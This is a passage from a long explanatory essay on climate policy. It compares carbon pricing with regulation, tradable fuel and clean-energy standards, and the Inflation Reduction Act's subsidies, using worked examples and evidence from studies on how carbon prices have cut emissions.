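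They cite a review by Tvinnereim and Mehling, which found that emissions under several well-known carbon prices had barely changed from their expected course. Lilliestam, Patt and Bersalli (2022), in *On the quality of emission reductions*, likewise found no evidence that carbon pricing had triggered zero-carbon investment, and scarce but consistent evidence that it had not. Most of the prices were low, however. In 2019 carbon prices covered about 20% of global emissions, and more than two-thirds of those emissions faced a price below $20 a tonne. At $20 the owner in the example would have no reason even to convert to gas, so disappointing results at such prices are weak evidence about how a high price would perform. It is harder to blame a low price for the result in Sweden, which the review also covered, because Sweden charged about $140.

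Rosenbloom and colleagues want policies fitted to each sector instead of a single carbon price. Governments would protect new technologies while they are small, help them spread, and then use bans, phase-outs and tighter standards to remove the old ones, as many have done with incandescent light bulbs. A carbon price could still be one of these policies. They agree that it works well for power stations, which are large, cannot easily move abroad and have alternatives available. They expect it to do much less in farming, which has millions of producers and is shaped by deep-rooted tastes in food, and in transport, where it often adds only pennies to a gallon and drivers cannot tell it from ordinary changes in the oil price.

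### The reply from defenders of pricing

The same journal published a rebuttal within months. In *Low-carbon transition improbable without carbon pricing*, van den Bergh and Botzen (2020) used the systems argument to defend carbon pricing. They argued that a carbon price is the one instrument that reaches the whole system, because it changes the choices of consumers, producers, investors and inventors in every sector at once, while a standard reaches one product. A family that saves money with a more efficient car may drive further or spend the savings on a flight, an effect known as rebound, and only a carbon price makes the extra driving and the flight more expensive too. They added that the long absence of a carbon price had helped to create the lock-in.

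Van den Bergh and Botzen (2024), in *Assessing Criticisms of Carbon Pricing*, also discuss the apple-picking analogy. They argue that it makes sense to leave the difficult apples until later, because technology lowers the cost of picking them over time. They also argue that the real problem involves millions of pickers, each with their own tree, and that a uniform price is most useful in that situation.

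That answer is right about costs that fall by themselves, but it does not deal with the gas plant, where the choice depends on the carbon price the owner expects. If the owner expects an average of $80 over the plant's life, gas gains $3,000 a year and wind gains $4,000, so the owner builds wind. Any expected average above $60 is enough. A carbon price can therefore avoid the dead end if investors believe future legislatures will raise it. A rule against new gas plants takes effect when somebody applies to build one, whatever the applicant believes about future legislatures. This gives regulation an advantage wherever long-term promises are not credible, but the regulator has to judge correctly, and in advance, that gas is a dead end.

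The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Van den Bergh and Botzen agree that innovation and lock-in call for additional policies. Their strongest objection is that critics of relying on pricing never compare their alternatives with it on effectiveness, cost and fairness. Rosenbloom and colleagues offer principles for choosing policies rather than a policy whose cost could be estimated, so they can show that a carbon price is insufficient but not that their own approach would do better.

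### Market failures that a price leaves in place

A narrower case for rules applies to markets where the person making the decision does not pay the carbon price or does not take full account of it. Many supporters of pricing accept rules in these markets. *Overcoming public resistance to carbon taxes*, which treats a carbon price as central, also calls for standards on the energy use of buildings, cars and appliances.

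Suppose a rented house has a boiler that emits four tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and insulation would cut that by one tonne. A carbon price of $60 a tonne adds $240 to the tenant's annual heating bill and makes the insulation worth an extra $60 a year, but only to the tenant. The landlord gains only if people will pay more rent for a well-insulated house, and they can't easily tell how well a house is insulated when they view it in summer. The tenant could pay for the insulation but may move out next year. A minimum standard for rented homes gets the work done, although it also requires the work in some houses where it isn't worth the cost.

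Car buyers pay for their own fuel, but they may give too little weight to future fuel costs. Suppose an efficient car costs $2,000 more than a similar model and saves $3,000 of petrol over its life. A buyer who counts only half the saving values it at $1,500 and chooses the other model. A carbon price of $60 a tonne adds about 53 cents to a $3.50 gallon, which raises the saving to about $3,460 and the half the buyer counts to $1,730. The carbon price would have to reach about $130 a tonne to persuade the buyer to choose the efficient car. A fuel-economy standard could lead the buyer to the efficient car without a carbon price that high and leave them $1,000 better off, before counting any benefit to the climate.

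Someone who drives half as far, though, would save only $1,500 and is right to refuse, and the regulator cannot tell the two buyers apart. Some estimates from car sales suggest that buyers count nearly all of the future saving, while others suggest that they count well under half. This is one reason that estimates of what fuel-economy rules cost differ so widely. Van den Bergh and Botzen point out that such mistakes do not raise emissions under a cap. If people respond less than expected, the permit price rises until someone makes the cuts. The mistakes do make the cuts more expensive, so a well-chosen rule could still reduce the total cost.

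Technologies that depend on networks raise a different difficulty for carbon pricing. Few people buy electric cars where there are no chargers, and few companies build chargers until people own electric cars. A carbon price makes both investments more attractive, but each side still has to guess whether the other will act. If a rule requires a rising share of new cars to be electric, charging companies can estimate roughly how many customers to expect. With a common standard for plugs, they also don't have to guess which design will prevail.

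### How a tradable performance standard works

Economists mainly object to regulation because it dictates who must cut emissions and how. A tradable performance standard avoids much of this problem. California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, which Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger ordered in 2007, limits the carbon intensity of transport fuel, which is the amount of greenhouse gas released per unit of energy, counted from the oil well or cornfield to the exhaust pipe. According to DieselNet, the limit falls each year. A supplier incurs deficits for fuel above the limit and earns credits for fuel below it. Each year it must cover its deficits with credits, and it can buy credits from others if it has too few.

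In round numbers, suppose petrol causes 12 kilograms of emissions a gallon and ethanol causes 6 kilograms for the same amount of energy. The state sets the limit at 10.8 kilograms, a tenth below petrol. Each gallon of petrol then creates a deficit of 1.2 kilograms, and each petrol-equivalent gallon of ethanol earns a credit of 4.8 kilograms. A supplier exactly meets the limit by selling four gallons of petrol for every petrol-equivalent gallon of ethanol. If credits trade at $200 a tonne, the standard and a carbon tax at the same rate would change each fuel's cost as follows.

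| Fuel, per petrol-equivalent gallon | Emissions | Carbon tax of $200 a tonne | Standard, with credits at $200 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 12 kg | $2.40 more | $0.24 more |
| Ethanol | 6 kg | $1.20 more | $0.96 less |
| Ethanol's advantage over petrol | 6 kg | $1.20 | $1.20 |

The standard works like a tax on the dirty fuel and a subsidy for the cleaner one. A 24-cent charge on each of four gallons of petrol funds a 96-cent subsidy for one gallon of ethanol, so the government neither collects nor spends anything. The standard gives companies the same incentive as the tax when they choose which fuel to make, but it gives drivers a much weaker incentive to drive less.

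Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009), in *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, expressed this in one equation. The price of fuel i satisfies

pᵢ = MCᵢ + λ(bᵢ − s),

where MCᵢ is the cost of producing one more unit, λ is the credit price, bᵢ is the fuel's carbon intensity and s is the standard. The term λbᵢ is an ordinary carbon tax. The term λs is a subsidy for every unit of energy sold, clean or dirty, which in the example is $2.16 a gallon.

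The hidden subsidy allows a regulator to reward clean fuel generously while hardly affecting the pump price. Around 2020, credits under California's fuel standard sold for about $200 a tonne, compared with about $20 for permits in the state's cap-and-trade market. Each programme added roughly 20 cents to a gallon of petrol, but the fuel standard offered ten times as much for each tonne of emissions avoided. State officials had expected cellulosic ethanol and hydrogen to benefit most, but renewable diesel, biodiesel and electricity did well instead, so a technology standard written in 2007 would probably have favoured the wrong fuels.

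The response was so large that credits far outnumbered deficits, and the credit price fell sharply. Suppliers earned 37.16 million credits in 2024 against 23.48 million deficits, according to IETA's *California Low Carbon Fuel Standard* (2025), and by the end of March 2025 the surplus had reached 40.22 million. Weaver's *Five Noteworthy Provisions in the LCFS Amendment* attributes the surplus to an unexpected volume of renewable diesel and of gas and electricity made from dairy and pig manure. The manure-based fuels have carbon scores far below zero because making them captures methane that would otherwise escape. Regulators had set a target that firms could beat too easily, as had happened in the EU's carbon market, and California tightened its limits from July 2025.

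Those manure scores also show that this kind of standard requires officials to estimate the emissions of every fuel from its source onwards, though they do not need to know what any firm's cuts will cost. Suppliers gain from a low estimate. Under the amended rules, a producer whose verified carbon intensity is higher than the certified figure incurs a deficit of four times the difference, according to the *2025 LCFS Amendment Implementation FAQ* (2025) from CARB, the state agency that runs the programme.

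### How a clean fuel standard can raise emissions

A standard that limits emissions per unit of energy does not limit total energy use, so total emissions can still rise. Suppose that before the standard, drivers use 90 gallons of petrol and ethanol equivalent to another 10 gallons of petrol, which together emit 1,140 kilograms. The standard requires four gallons of petrol to one of ethanol, measured the same way. If total fuel use stays at 100 gallons, the mix becomes 80 and 20, and emissions fall to 1,080 kilograms. Suppliers could also comply by selling 88 gallons of petrol and 22 of ethanol. The average would still be 10.8 kilograms a gallon, but emissions would rise to 1,188 kilograms, because the subsidy would have increased ethanol use far more than the tax reduced petrol use.

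Holland and colleagues proved that a fuel standard can raise emissions in a competitive market. This is most likely when sales of the cleaner fuel respond strongly to its price and petrol sales do not, or when the standard is lax, since a lax standard taxes petrol lightly and subsidises ethanol heavily. Emissions can rise only if total energy use rises, by more than 5.6% in the example. For the same reasons, the best choice of standard is sometimes to have none.

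In a simulation of a national carbon-intensity standard for American petrol and ethanol, an increase in emissions was unlikely. Under some assumptions, a 10% cut in carbon intensity reduced emissions by as much as 45%. Cost was the greater problem, because the cuts averaged between $307 and $2,272 a tonne, compared with $60 to $868 for the same cuts under an efficient policy. The surest ways to reduce emissions, such as sharing a car, taking a bus or driving less, don't help a supplier meet the standard.

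In the example, adding a fuel tax of $2.16 a gallon would cancel the subsidy and turn the standard into a carbon tax. Alternatively, the regulator could measure each firm's emissions against its past energy sales instead of its current ones, so that extra ethanol sales earned no subsidy. Both remedies would raise the price of driving, and politicians liked the standard because it avoided that. But the paradox about emissions should fade as electricity replaces ethanol as the alternative to petrol, because selling more of a fuel that emits almost nothing does little harm to the climate.

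### Clean electricity standards and existing taxes

The taxes that people already pay affect whether holding down energy prices is a defect in a standard. *General Equilibrium Impacts of a Federal Clean Energy Standard* (Goulder, Hafstead and Williams, 2016) takes those taxes into account for electricity. A clean energy standard requires a minimum share of power to come from low-emission sources, with tradable credits. At the time, 29 US states had a version limited to renewable power.

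A carbon price makes electricity more expensive, which raises the prices of other goods, so a day's wages or a year's return on savings buys less. People then work and invest slightly less, which is harmful because existing taxes already discourage both. Economists call this the tax-interaction effect. A clean energy standard includes a subsidy for electricity, so it raises electricity prices by less and does less of this damage.

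A carbon price can make up for some of the damage if its revenue pays for cuts in other taxes. In the model of Goulder and colleagues, each extra dollar raised from personal income tax costs the public 86 cents on top of the dollar. The figure is $1.72 for corporate income tax and $1.30 for a tax on electricity, a capital-intensive industry. So, at least for small emissions cuts, spending a dollar to hold down electricity prices does more good than cutting personal income tax by a dollar, but less than cutting corporate income tax by a dollar.

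They simulated standards that raised the clean share of electricity from 42% in 2013 to 60%, 70% or 80% by 2035, with gas counting as half clean. They compared each standard with an auctioned cap on power-station emissions that achieved the same cuts, with the revenue used to lower personal income tax. The standard was slightly cheaper at the 60% target, at $5.92 a tonne against $6.21 for the cap, but more expensive at 70% ($10.38 against $9.46) and 80% ($16.05 against $14.19). The ranking changes because a tougher standard contains a larger subsidy, which forgoes more of the emissions cuts that could come from using less electricity.

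The result depends on how the policies are designed. When gas earned no credit, the standard cost more than the cap even at the 60% target, at $8.19 against $6.36. The cap was also cheaper at every target when its revenue went to corporate tax cuts. But the standard was cheaper at all three targets when the government gave the permits away or returned the revenue in equal payments. The economists who signed the 2019 statement proposed returning the revenue from their carbon tax in equal payments.

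These findings are consistent with the theory behind carbon pricing. Goulder and colleagues point out that a carbon tax that used its revenue to subsidise electricity would be identical to the standard, so a tax with the best possible use of revenue can never do worse. Their cap also covered only power stations. Rausch and Mowers found clean and renewable energy standards substantially more costly than a carbon price on the whole economy, as one would expect, because such a price can also draw on cheap cuts outside the power sector. Goulder and colleagues do show that a modest standard can match a modest power-sector carbon price of the kind that legislatures often pass, with free permits or rebates.

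### Costs that voters do not see

Policies that raise prices only slightly are also easier to pass. Holland and colleagues list the political attractions of a fuel standard: it isn't a tax, it lets emissions rise in years of high demand, and it has no direct effect on petrol prices, to which politicians are very sensitive. They note that nobody mentioned prices in California's early discussions of its standard. Rosenbloom and colleagues point out that opponents of carbon pricing have used its transparent price, which economists regard as a virtue, to win elections and reverse climate policies in Canada, France and Australia.

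Van den Bergh and Botzen answer that every serious climate policy meets resistance, that almost 60 jurisdictions had a carbon price by 2020, and that the critics offer no evidence that equally effective rules are more popular. The number of jurisdictions is weak evidence because most of the emissions covered faced a price below $20. The IPCC's finding that regulation often has more political support than pricing also counts against their argument, though it doesn't show whether that support would survive rules strict enough to cut emissions as much as a high carbon price would.

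The standard's smaller effect on prices is partly genuine. In the fuel example, drivers avoid most of the $2.40 a gallon because the government isn't collecting it, and they don't have to trust anyone to give it back. Making the cleaner fuel is still a real cost, as it would be under a tax, but no public budget records it. Holland and colleagues put the cost of a national 10% standard at between $80 billion and $760 billion a year, an amount that would get much more legislative scrutiny if it were a tax.

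The main objection to relying on hidden costs is that they can vary widely between industries without anyone having chosen the difference. Under a carbon tax of $60 a tonne, voters can see the most that any firm will pay to cut a tonne. Ordinary rules include no such figure, so a government can impose cuts costing $20 a tonne on one industry and $500 on another. Van den Bergh and Botzen argue that rules made sector by sector tend to be ad hoc, costly and open to lobbying. Rules also raise no money to compensate the people who end up paying, and Rausch and Mowers found that clean energy standards take a larger share of income from poorer households.

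Tradable standards are less open to this objection than other rules because their credits have a public price. California caps the credit price in its year-end clearance market at $200, adjusted for inflation, which gives voters a rough upper limit on the cost of cutting a tonne of emissions. In any case, a rule's costs are hidden mainly from voters, while the firms that have to comply know them well and can lobby for repeal, as they have in the United States.

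## The case for green industrial policy and the design of the Inflation Reduction Act

Advocates of green industrial policy want more firms to lobby for climate action. They favor subsidies because firms that depend on a subsidy lobby to keep it, whereas firms that bear the cost of a climate rule lobby to weaken it. They also argue on economic grounds that the first buyers of a clean technology make it cheaper for later buyers. The IRA's drafters drew on both arguments and had to write a bill that could pass an evenly split Senate.

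### What early buyers do for later ones

Suppose a solar panel costs $120 and is worth $100 to each buyer, even with a carbon price in force, so nobody buys it. If 1,000 people bought one, manufacturers would learn enough to bring the cost down to $90, and the next 10,000 buyers would gain $10 each. A subsidy of $20 on each of the first 1,000 panels would cost $20,000 and bring later buyers $100,000. A manufacturer that sold its first panels at a loss to learn the same things wouldn't recover the money, because rivals would copy what it learned and undercut it.

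Economists call this benefit to rivals and later buyers a knowledge spillover. Inventors face the same problem, because they capture only part of the value of their research. Driesen and Popp (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*, point out that patents only partly solve this, because they expire and require the inventor to publish the idea, which lets competitors build on it.

Germany's feed-in tariff, which paid producers of renewable power more than the market price, is the usual example. Driesen and Popp cite an estimate that the solar subsidies raised demand for solar power by 78% between 2010 and 2015. More than half of that increase came from lower costs due to innovation that the subsidies induced. Much of the cost reduction happened in China, which German politicians had probably not intended, as manufacturers there expanded to supply the German market.

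Spillovers justify smaller subsidies than this success suggests. Driesen and Popp report that, in most studies, the effect of learning from production is too small to justify the mix of subsidies the United States has used. Relying more on pricing and research support would have cost less. They see a stronger case for subsidies where equipment lasts for decades, since a dirty steelworks built today will be expensive to convert later. But paying for early adoption can lock in an inferior version of the technology.

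### How research follows the market

Spillovers explain why companies do too little research, but not why so much of it goes into fossil fuels. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models the choice between clean and dirty research. The model economy uses two inputs, one clean and one dirty, which workers produce with machines. In each period, scientists choose which sector's machines to improve, and a successful scientist earns the profit on the better machine for one period. Each improvement builds on earlier ones in the same sector.

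Scientists go where they expect the larger profit. The profit from clean research, divided by the profit from dirty research, is

(ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)ᵏ × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad),

where c and d stand for clean and dirty, η is the chance that research succeeds, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers in the sector and A is the quality of its technology. The exponent k is a constant, equal to 1.5 in their simulations.

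The price term favours the backward sector, whose product is scarce and expensive, while the last term favours the advanced sector because it has better technology to build on. If users can switch fairly easily between the inputs, the advanced sector also employs more workers and so offers a larger market for new machines, and these two advantages together outweigh the price term. Fossil technology started ahead, so without policy all research goes into it, its lead grows, and pollution rises until the environment collapses.

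A subsidy for clean research can reverse this. While the subsidy lasts, clean technology improves and dirty technology does not. Once the clean sector has caught up, scientists keep working in it for the profits, and the government can end the subsidy.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax. The tax addresses the damage from today's emissions, and the subsidy rewards today's research for its value to later scientists, which the market ignores. A carbon tax alone can also redirect research by shrinking the market for dirty machines, but it has to be higher. In one simulation it had to start 40 times higher than it would alongside the subsidy, though the tax in the combined policy was very low. Relying on the tax alone usually did less harm than delaying action, and in one case waiting ten years was as bad as a permanent 8.5% cut in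 consumption.

If a legislature refuses to pass a carbon tax, the outcome in the model depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between the clean and dirty inputs. When the price of the clean input falls by 1% relative to the dirty one, use of the clean input relative to the dirty one rises by about ε%.

- If ε is at least k, a temporary research subsidy prevents disaster on its own, provided the environment starts in good enough condition.
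- If ε is between 1 and k, the use of dirty inputs keeps growing even after all research has become clean. Better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, and the extra demand for dirty inputs outweighs the switching. The government then needs a permanent policy.
- If ε is below 1, the economy needs more of both inputs in order to grow, and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate ε but tried values of 3 and 10, both above the threshold. They argued that ε should be high for clean and fossil energy, at least once people can store and transport clean power efficiently. Cheaper batteries have since made that more plausible. Under the best policy, clean inputs reached 90% of production within 30 years when ε was 10, but took more than a century when it was 3, even with a very low discount rate. A subsidy without a tax may therefore eventually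 shift production to clean inputs but still allow a great deal of warming first.

Good evidence shows that research responds to prices. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Aghion and others, examined car-industry patents across 80 countries. Firms patented more clean technology and less dirty technology when they faced higher fuel prices, including tax, and firms with a history of clean invention tended to continue it. These findings support the model, but they also show that a price can steer research.

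The IRA fits the model only partly, because most of its money went to producing and buying clean technology. That spending enlarges the clean market, which attracts researchers, but the government has to subsidize each turbine and car.

### How subsidies build a coalition

A carbon price immediately hurts coal companies and their workers, who are well organised. The people it helps are scattered across the world, and many are not yet born. A subsidy for wind power helps each wind company a lot and costs each taxpayer a little.

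Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a strategy based on this asymmetry in the journal *Science* in 2015. They argued that governments should begin with generous support for particular clean industries, and use the political influence of those industries to pass a carbon price later. "Carrots buy sticks", they wrote, as quoted by Hulac (2015) in *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*. Kelsey accepted that subsidies are less efficient at first, but argued in *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), the university's account of the paper, that they could still lower the total cost if they speed up the whole process.

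Under the probability-weighted comparison that Stavins proposed, the value of a subsidy depends heavily on whether it makes a later carbon tax more or less likely. In the earlier example, the subsidy had a 50% chance of passing and expected benefits of $15 billion. If enacting it raises the later chances of the $100 billion carbon tax from 10% to 30%, and the benefits of the two policies add up, the subsidy's expected benefits rise to $25 billion. If enacting it instead lets politicians forget about the tax, and the tax's chances drop to zero, they fall to $10 billion.

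As evidence, Meckling and colleagues found that 35 of the 54 national and regional governments that had a carbon price by 2013 had previously adopted a feed-in tariff or a renewable power mandate. The count is suggestive, but it leaves out governments that supported renewables and never priced carbon. Voters' concern about the climate might also explain both policies. Kelsey pointed out that cap-and-trade failed in Australia and in the US Congress, where strong renewable policies had not come first.

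Driesen and Popp add an international version of the argument. Countries can gain a competitive advantage by not pricing carbon when another country does, whereas they feel pressure to match another country's subsidies for clean industries. After the IRA passed, Canada announced subsidies and the European Union made it easier for member states to offer them. But poorer countries may be unable to afford to match such subsidies, and carbon pricing can spread too. Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and Türkiye have all considered a carbon price in response to the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports, according to Bistline, Clausing and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Policy Reform Options in 2025*.

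### Budget reconciliation

Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster. In 2022 the Democrats had 50 and the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. They therefore used budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending laws that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, as the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 (IRA)* explains. Senators can strike provisions from a reconciliation bill if they have no effect on the budget or a merely incidental one. An ordinary rule requiring power companies to supply a certain share of clean electricity would not have survived. Tax credits met this test easily, and Congress already had several to extend, including one for wind power dating from 1992.

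Reconciliation does not explain why the law contained no carbon tax, since a carbon tax raises revenue and suits the procedure at least as well. Even a clean electricity standard could have qualified as a system of fees and rewards, which is how Bistline and colleagues modelled one for 2025 so that it would comply.

The tighter constraint was that the Democrats could not lose a single vote. The law firm Steptoe recounts that in December 2021 Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, refused to support the Build Back Better Act, the IRA's larger predecessor. On 27 July 2022 Manchin and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, released a smaller bill, which the Senate passed with changes eleven days later.

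The bill also raised taxes, mainly through a 15% minimum tax on very profitable corporations and a 1% tax on share buybacks. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the bill's tax provisions would together raise $90.7 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 (H.R. 5376)* (2022). The bill's supporters could therefore present a large climate subsidy as part of a law that reduced the deficit.

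### The tax credits and the methane fee

The table sets out the main credits as they stood in 2023, using the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Tax Provisions* (2024).

| Credit | Full amount | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity production | About 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for ten years | Local prevailing wages and apprenticeships; otherwise a fifth as much |
| Electricity investment | 30% of the cost of the plant | The same |
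| Manufacturing | A payment for each component, or 10% of the cost of producing critical minerals | Production in the United States |
| New electric car | $7,500 | North American assembly, sourcing rules for the battery, and limits on the car's price and the buyer's income |
| Commercial vehicle | $7,500, or $40,000 for a heavy one | A business or tax-exempt buyer; no sourcing rules |
| Used electric car | 30% of the price, up to $4,000 | Price of $25,000 or less, and a limit on the buyer's income |

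A wind farm that generates 300 million kilowatt-hours a year would earn about $8.4 million a year from the production credit. A solar farm that costs $100 million would earn an investment credit of $30 million. The credit would rise to $40 million if the farm used enough American steel, iron and manufactured parts, and to $50 million if it were also in an "energy community", such as an area with a closed coal mine.

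Developers could choose between the two electricity credits, and the choice affects how much clean power the public gets for its money. Driesen and Popp report that wind farms that took an investment subsidy between 2009 and 2012 produced 10% less power than those paid for their output. A developer who is paid per kilowatt-hour has more reason to find a windy site.

From 2025 the law offered tax credits to any new power plant with no net greenhouse gas emissions, rather than only to the technologies it had previously listed. The credits would begin to phase out after 2032 or after the power sector's emissions had fallen to a quarter of their 2022 level, whichever came later.

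Companies that owed no tax had long been unable to use tax credits. The IRA let companies sell most of their credits to firms with tax to pay, and in 2023 these typically sold for 89 to 95 cents on the dollar. Cities, tribes, charities and other bodies that pay no income tax could claim cash instead.

The credit for new cars came in two halves of $3,750. A car qualified for one half if a minimum share of its battery's critical minerals came from the United States, a country with a US free trade agreement, or recycling in North America. That minimum began at 40% in 2023 and was due to reach 80% in 2027. A car qualified for the other half if a minimum share of its battery's components came from North America. That minimum began at 50% and was due to reach 100% in 2029. The law also denied the credit to cars whose batteries had parts or minerals from a "foreign entity of concern", which includes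 companies under the control of the Chinese government.

The methane fee applied to oil and gas operations with high emissions, but Driesen and Popp note that it exempted emissions that complied with federal standards. So it was partly a penalty for failing to meet a regulation.

### Why the cost had no ceiling

Congress set the amount of each payment but did not limit the number of payments for the largest credits. This gave investors certainty, because a company planning a factory needed only to meet the conditions to receive the credit. The IRA also put $10 billion into a separate credit that companies had to compete for, so they could not know when planning a factory whether they would receive it. Spending on an uncapped subsidy also rises as it attracts more investment, which supporters considered an advantage.

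The drawback was that nobody knew how much the subsidies would cost. The Joint Committee on Taxation first put the energy credits and deductions at $271 billion for 2022 to 2031. In February 2024 the Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year projection for the clean energy provisions by $428 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*. Michel's *Energy Tax Subsidies Could Top $1.8 Trillion* reports a revised estimate of $736 billion for 2022 to 2031 from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget.

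The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* attributes about $204 billion of the $428 billion revision to wind, solar, battery manufacturing and other credits, mostly because companies were investing more than expected. The remaining $224 billion concerned vehicles, and included lost petrol tax as well as claims for the credit. The Treasury had decided to count leased cars as commercial vehicles, which exempted them from the sourcing rules and the limits on price and income, so dealers leased more cars. The Environmental Protection Agency had also proposed stricter vehicle emissions standards, which would increase sales of electric cars, raising claims for the credit and reducing petrol tax revenue.

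Outside estimates went higher. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Budgetary Cost of Climate and energy provisions in the Inflation Reduction Act* raised its ten-year figure from $384.9 billion to $1,045 billion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the subsidies, estimated between $936 billion and $1.97 trillion. The range is wide because the cost depends on how fast people adopt the technologies. Faster adoption also means more clean energy, so a rising cost is only partly a sign of failure. But it undermined the claim that the law would reduce the deficit, and it made the credits tempting to cut for any Congress looking for money.

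### Investment in Republican districts

No Republican in Congress voted for the IRA, so its long-term survival depended on Republicans later choosing to defend it. Its supporters expected investment to persuade them. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, described the hope as a "green spiral", in which investment and standards make clean technology cheaper and win support for stronger policy. It said this required a lasting coalition across party lines.

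The location of the law's subsidies served that aim. The bonus for energy communities covered places with significant employment in coal, oil or gas, and areas around coal mines closed since 1999 or coal power stations retired since 2009. Many of these places vote Republican. The manufacturing credit was available wherever companies built factories, and Republican states attracted many. The law also offered car makers $2 billion in grants to convert existing factories, which gave an industry long invested in petrol engines a stake in electric ones. Bistline and colleagues thought in 2024 that the location of investment might keep the law intact, but Congress repealed much of it the following year.

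### The cost of domestic-content rules

The rules meant to create American jobs also made clean energy more expensive. The $100 million solar farm earns an extra $10 million for using American materials, so its owner gains by choosing them as long as they add less than $10 million to the cost. The public can then pay $10 million more for the same cut in emissions. Congress anticipated the problem. The law reduced payments to large projects that claimed cash in place of a credit and lacked domestic content, but it waived the reduction if American materials would add more than 25% to construction costs.

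Driesen and Popp add that the rules probably conflict with international trade law, which generally forbids discrimination against foreign goods. The EU, Japan and Britain complained. Germany's experience also counts against these rules. Solar power became cheap partly because Chinese factories supplied Germany's subsidised market, and a German domestic-content rule would have obstructed that supply.

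The defence is mainly political. Few voters at home have a reason to defend subsidies that support factories abroad, so if Meckling and colleagues are right, accepting some extra cost makes the law more durable. That trade-off is reasonable only if the coalition forms before opponents gain the power to repeal the law. The leasing rule also made the trade-off worse from the start, because it let dealers collect $7,500 on cars that did nothing for American battery makers.

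### Fossil energy stays cheap

A subsidy lowers the price of clean energy but does not change the price of fossil energy. Suppose, in round numbers, that a coal plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide, a gas plant costs $35 and emits 0.4 tonnes, and a new wind farm costs $45. The production credit, worth $28 a megawatt-hour, lowers the cost of wind to $17, so wind displaces coal whenever it blows. On still days the grid returns to coal, which is still cheaper than gas. Under a carbon tax of $40 a tonne, coal would cost $70, gas $51 and wind $45, so the grid would use wind when it was available and gas the rest of the time. Higher prices would also lead customers to use less electricity.

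Subsidies for efficient equipment can increase energy use. Driesen and Popp describe a Mexican programme that paid households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners between 2009 and 2012. New refrigerators cut electricity use by about 8%, but new air conditioners raised it because people ran them more, which is known as the rebound effect. About half of the participants would have replaced their appliances anyway, so their subsidies lacked additionality.

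Cheap electricity does help the climate in one way, by making electric cars and heat pumps more attractive. But paying more for clean power is a weak substitute for charging for emissions. When Bistline and colleagues simulated a 50% increase in the IRA's electricity credits, emissions fell modestly further, at a higher cost to the treasury. They also simulated adding a carbon fee that rose from $15 a tonne in 2027 to $65 in 2035. Although it exempted petrol for motorists, the fee cut emissions significantly further and recovered much of the cost of the credits.

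## How much each instrument has cut emissions

Simulations like these depend on assumptions about how companies and households will respond. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990, and many governments have followed, so researchers can also look at what happened to emissions. They have studied carbon prices far more than standards or subsidies, though most of those prices were low.

### Measuring cuts against a comparison group

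Emissions can fall after a government introduces a carbon price for other reasons, such as a recession or cheap natural gas, so researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without the price. Suppose a factory inside a carbon market cuts its emissions from 100 tonnes to 80, while a similar factory outside goes from 100 to 90. If the first factory would have matched the second without the carbon price, it would have emitted 90 tonnes, so the price cut its emissions by 10 tonnes, or 11%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. When no single place or sector is similar enough, they may use a synthetic control, a weighted average of several whose combined emissions matched those of the one being studied before the price began.

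*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) pooled 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and cap-and-trade schemes. On average, emissions were 10.4% lower than they would have been without the carbon price. The reduction was statistically significant in 17 of the schemes, where it ranged from about 5% under British Columbia's carbon tax to 21% under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a cap-and-trade scheme for power stations in the north-eastern United States.

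Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues judged that 46% of the 80 studies had a medium or high risk of bias, for example because the comparison group was unsuitable or another policy had started at the same time. Leaving those studies out hardly changed the average cut. Correcting for publication bias changed it more. A small study can detect only a large effect, so if journals prefer clear results, the small studies they publish will tend to report effects that are too large. Only about 30% of the estimates came from data good enough to reliably detect a cut of average size. Using only those estimates lowered the average to 6.8% and the range to between 4% and 15%.

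### How low prices can have an effect

These cuts are surprisingly large for the prices involved. RGGI's price was only $3 a tonne. Allowances in China's eight regional pilot markets averaged less than $8, yet emissions there fell by 13.1%. The EU ETS, where the price averaged $20 over the years studied, cut emissions by 7.3%, and British Columbia's tax, which averaged $18, cut them by 5.4%.

One reason is that some cuts cost very little. In the earlier example, a coal plant costs $30 to run and emits one tonne per megawatt-hour, while a gas plant costs $35 and emits 0.4 tonnes. A carbon price just above $8 makes gas cheaper than coal, and switching cuts emissions by 60%. Raising the price to $24 brings no more switching, because a new wind farm at $45 becomes cheaper than the gas plant only above $25. A country with idle gas plants can therefore cut emissions more at a low carbon price than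 another country does at a high one.

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues also suggest that cuts are cheaper in China, and that a new carbon market can show firms that the government is serious about emissions. RGGI began around the time shale drilling made American gas cheap, which helped power stations in the scheme switch to gas.

Schemes with higher carbon prices did not cut emissions more. This is only weak evidence that the price level doesn't matter, because 91% of the variation in prices was between schemes, which differ in many other ways. Within a scheme, a higher price should still cut emissions more. Research on fuel prices generally finds that a 1% increase lowers fuel use by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run.

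### Annual and total cuts

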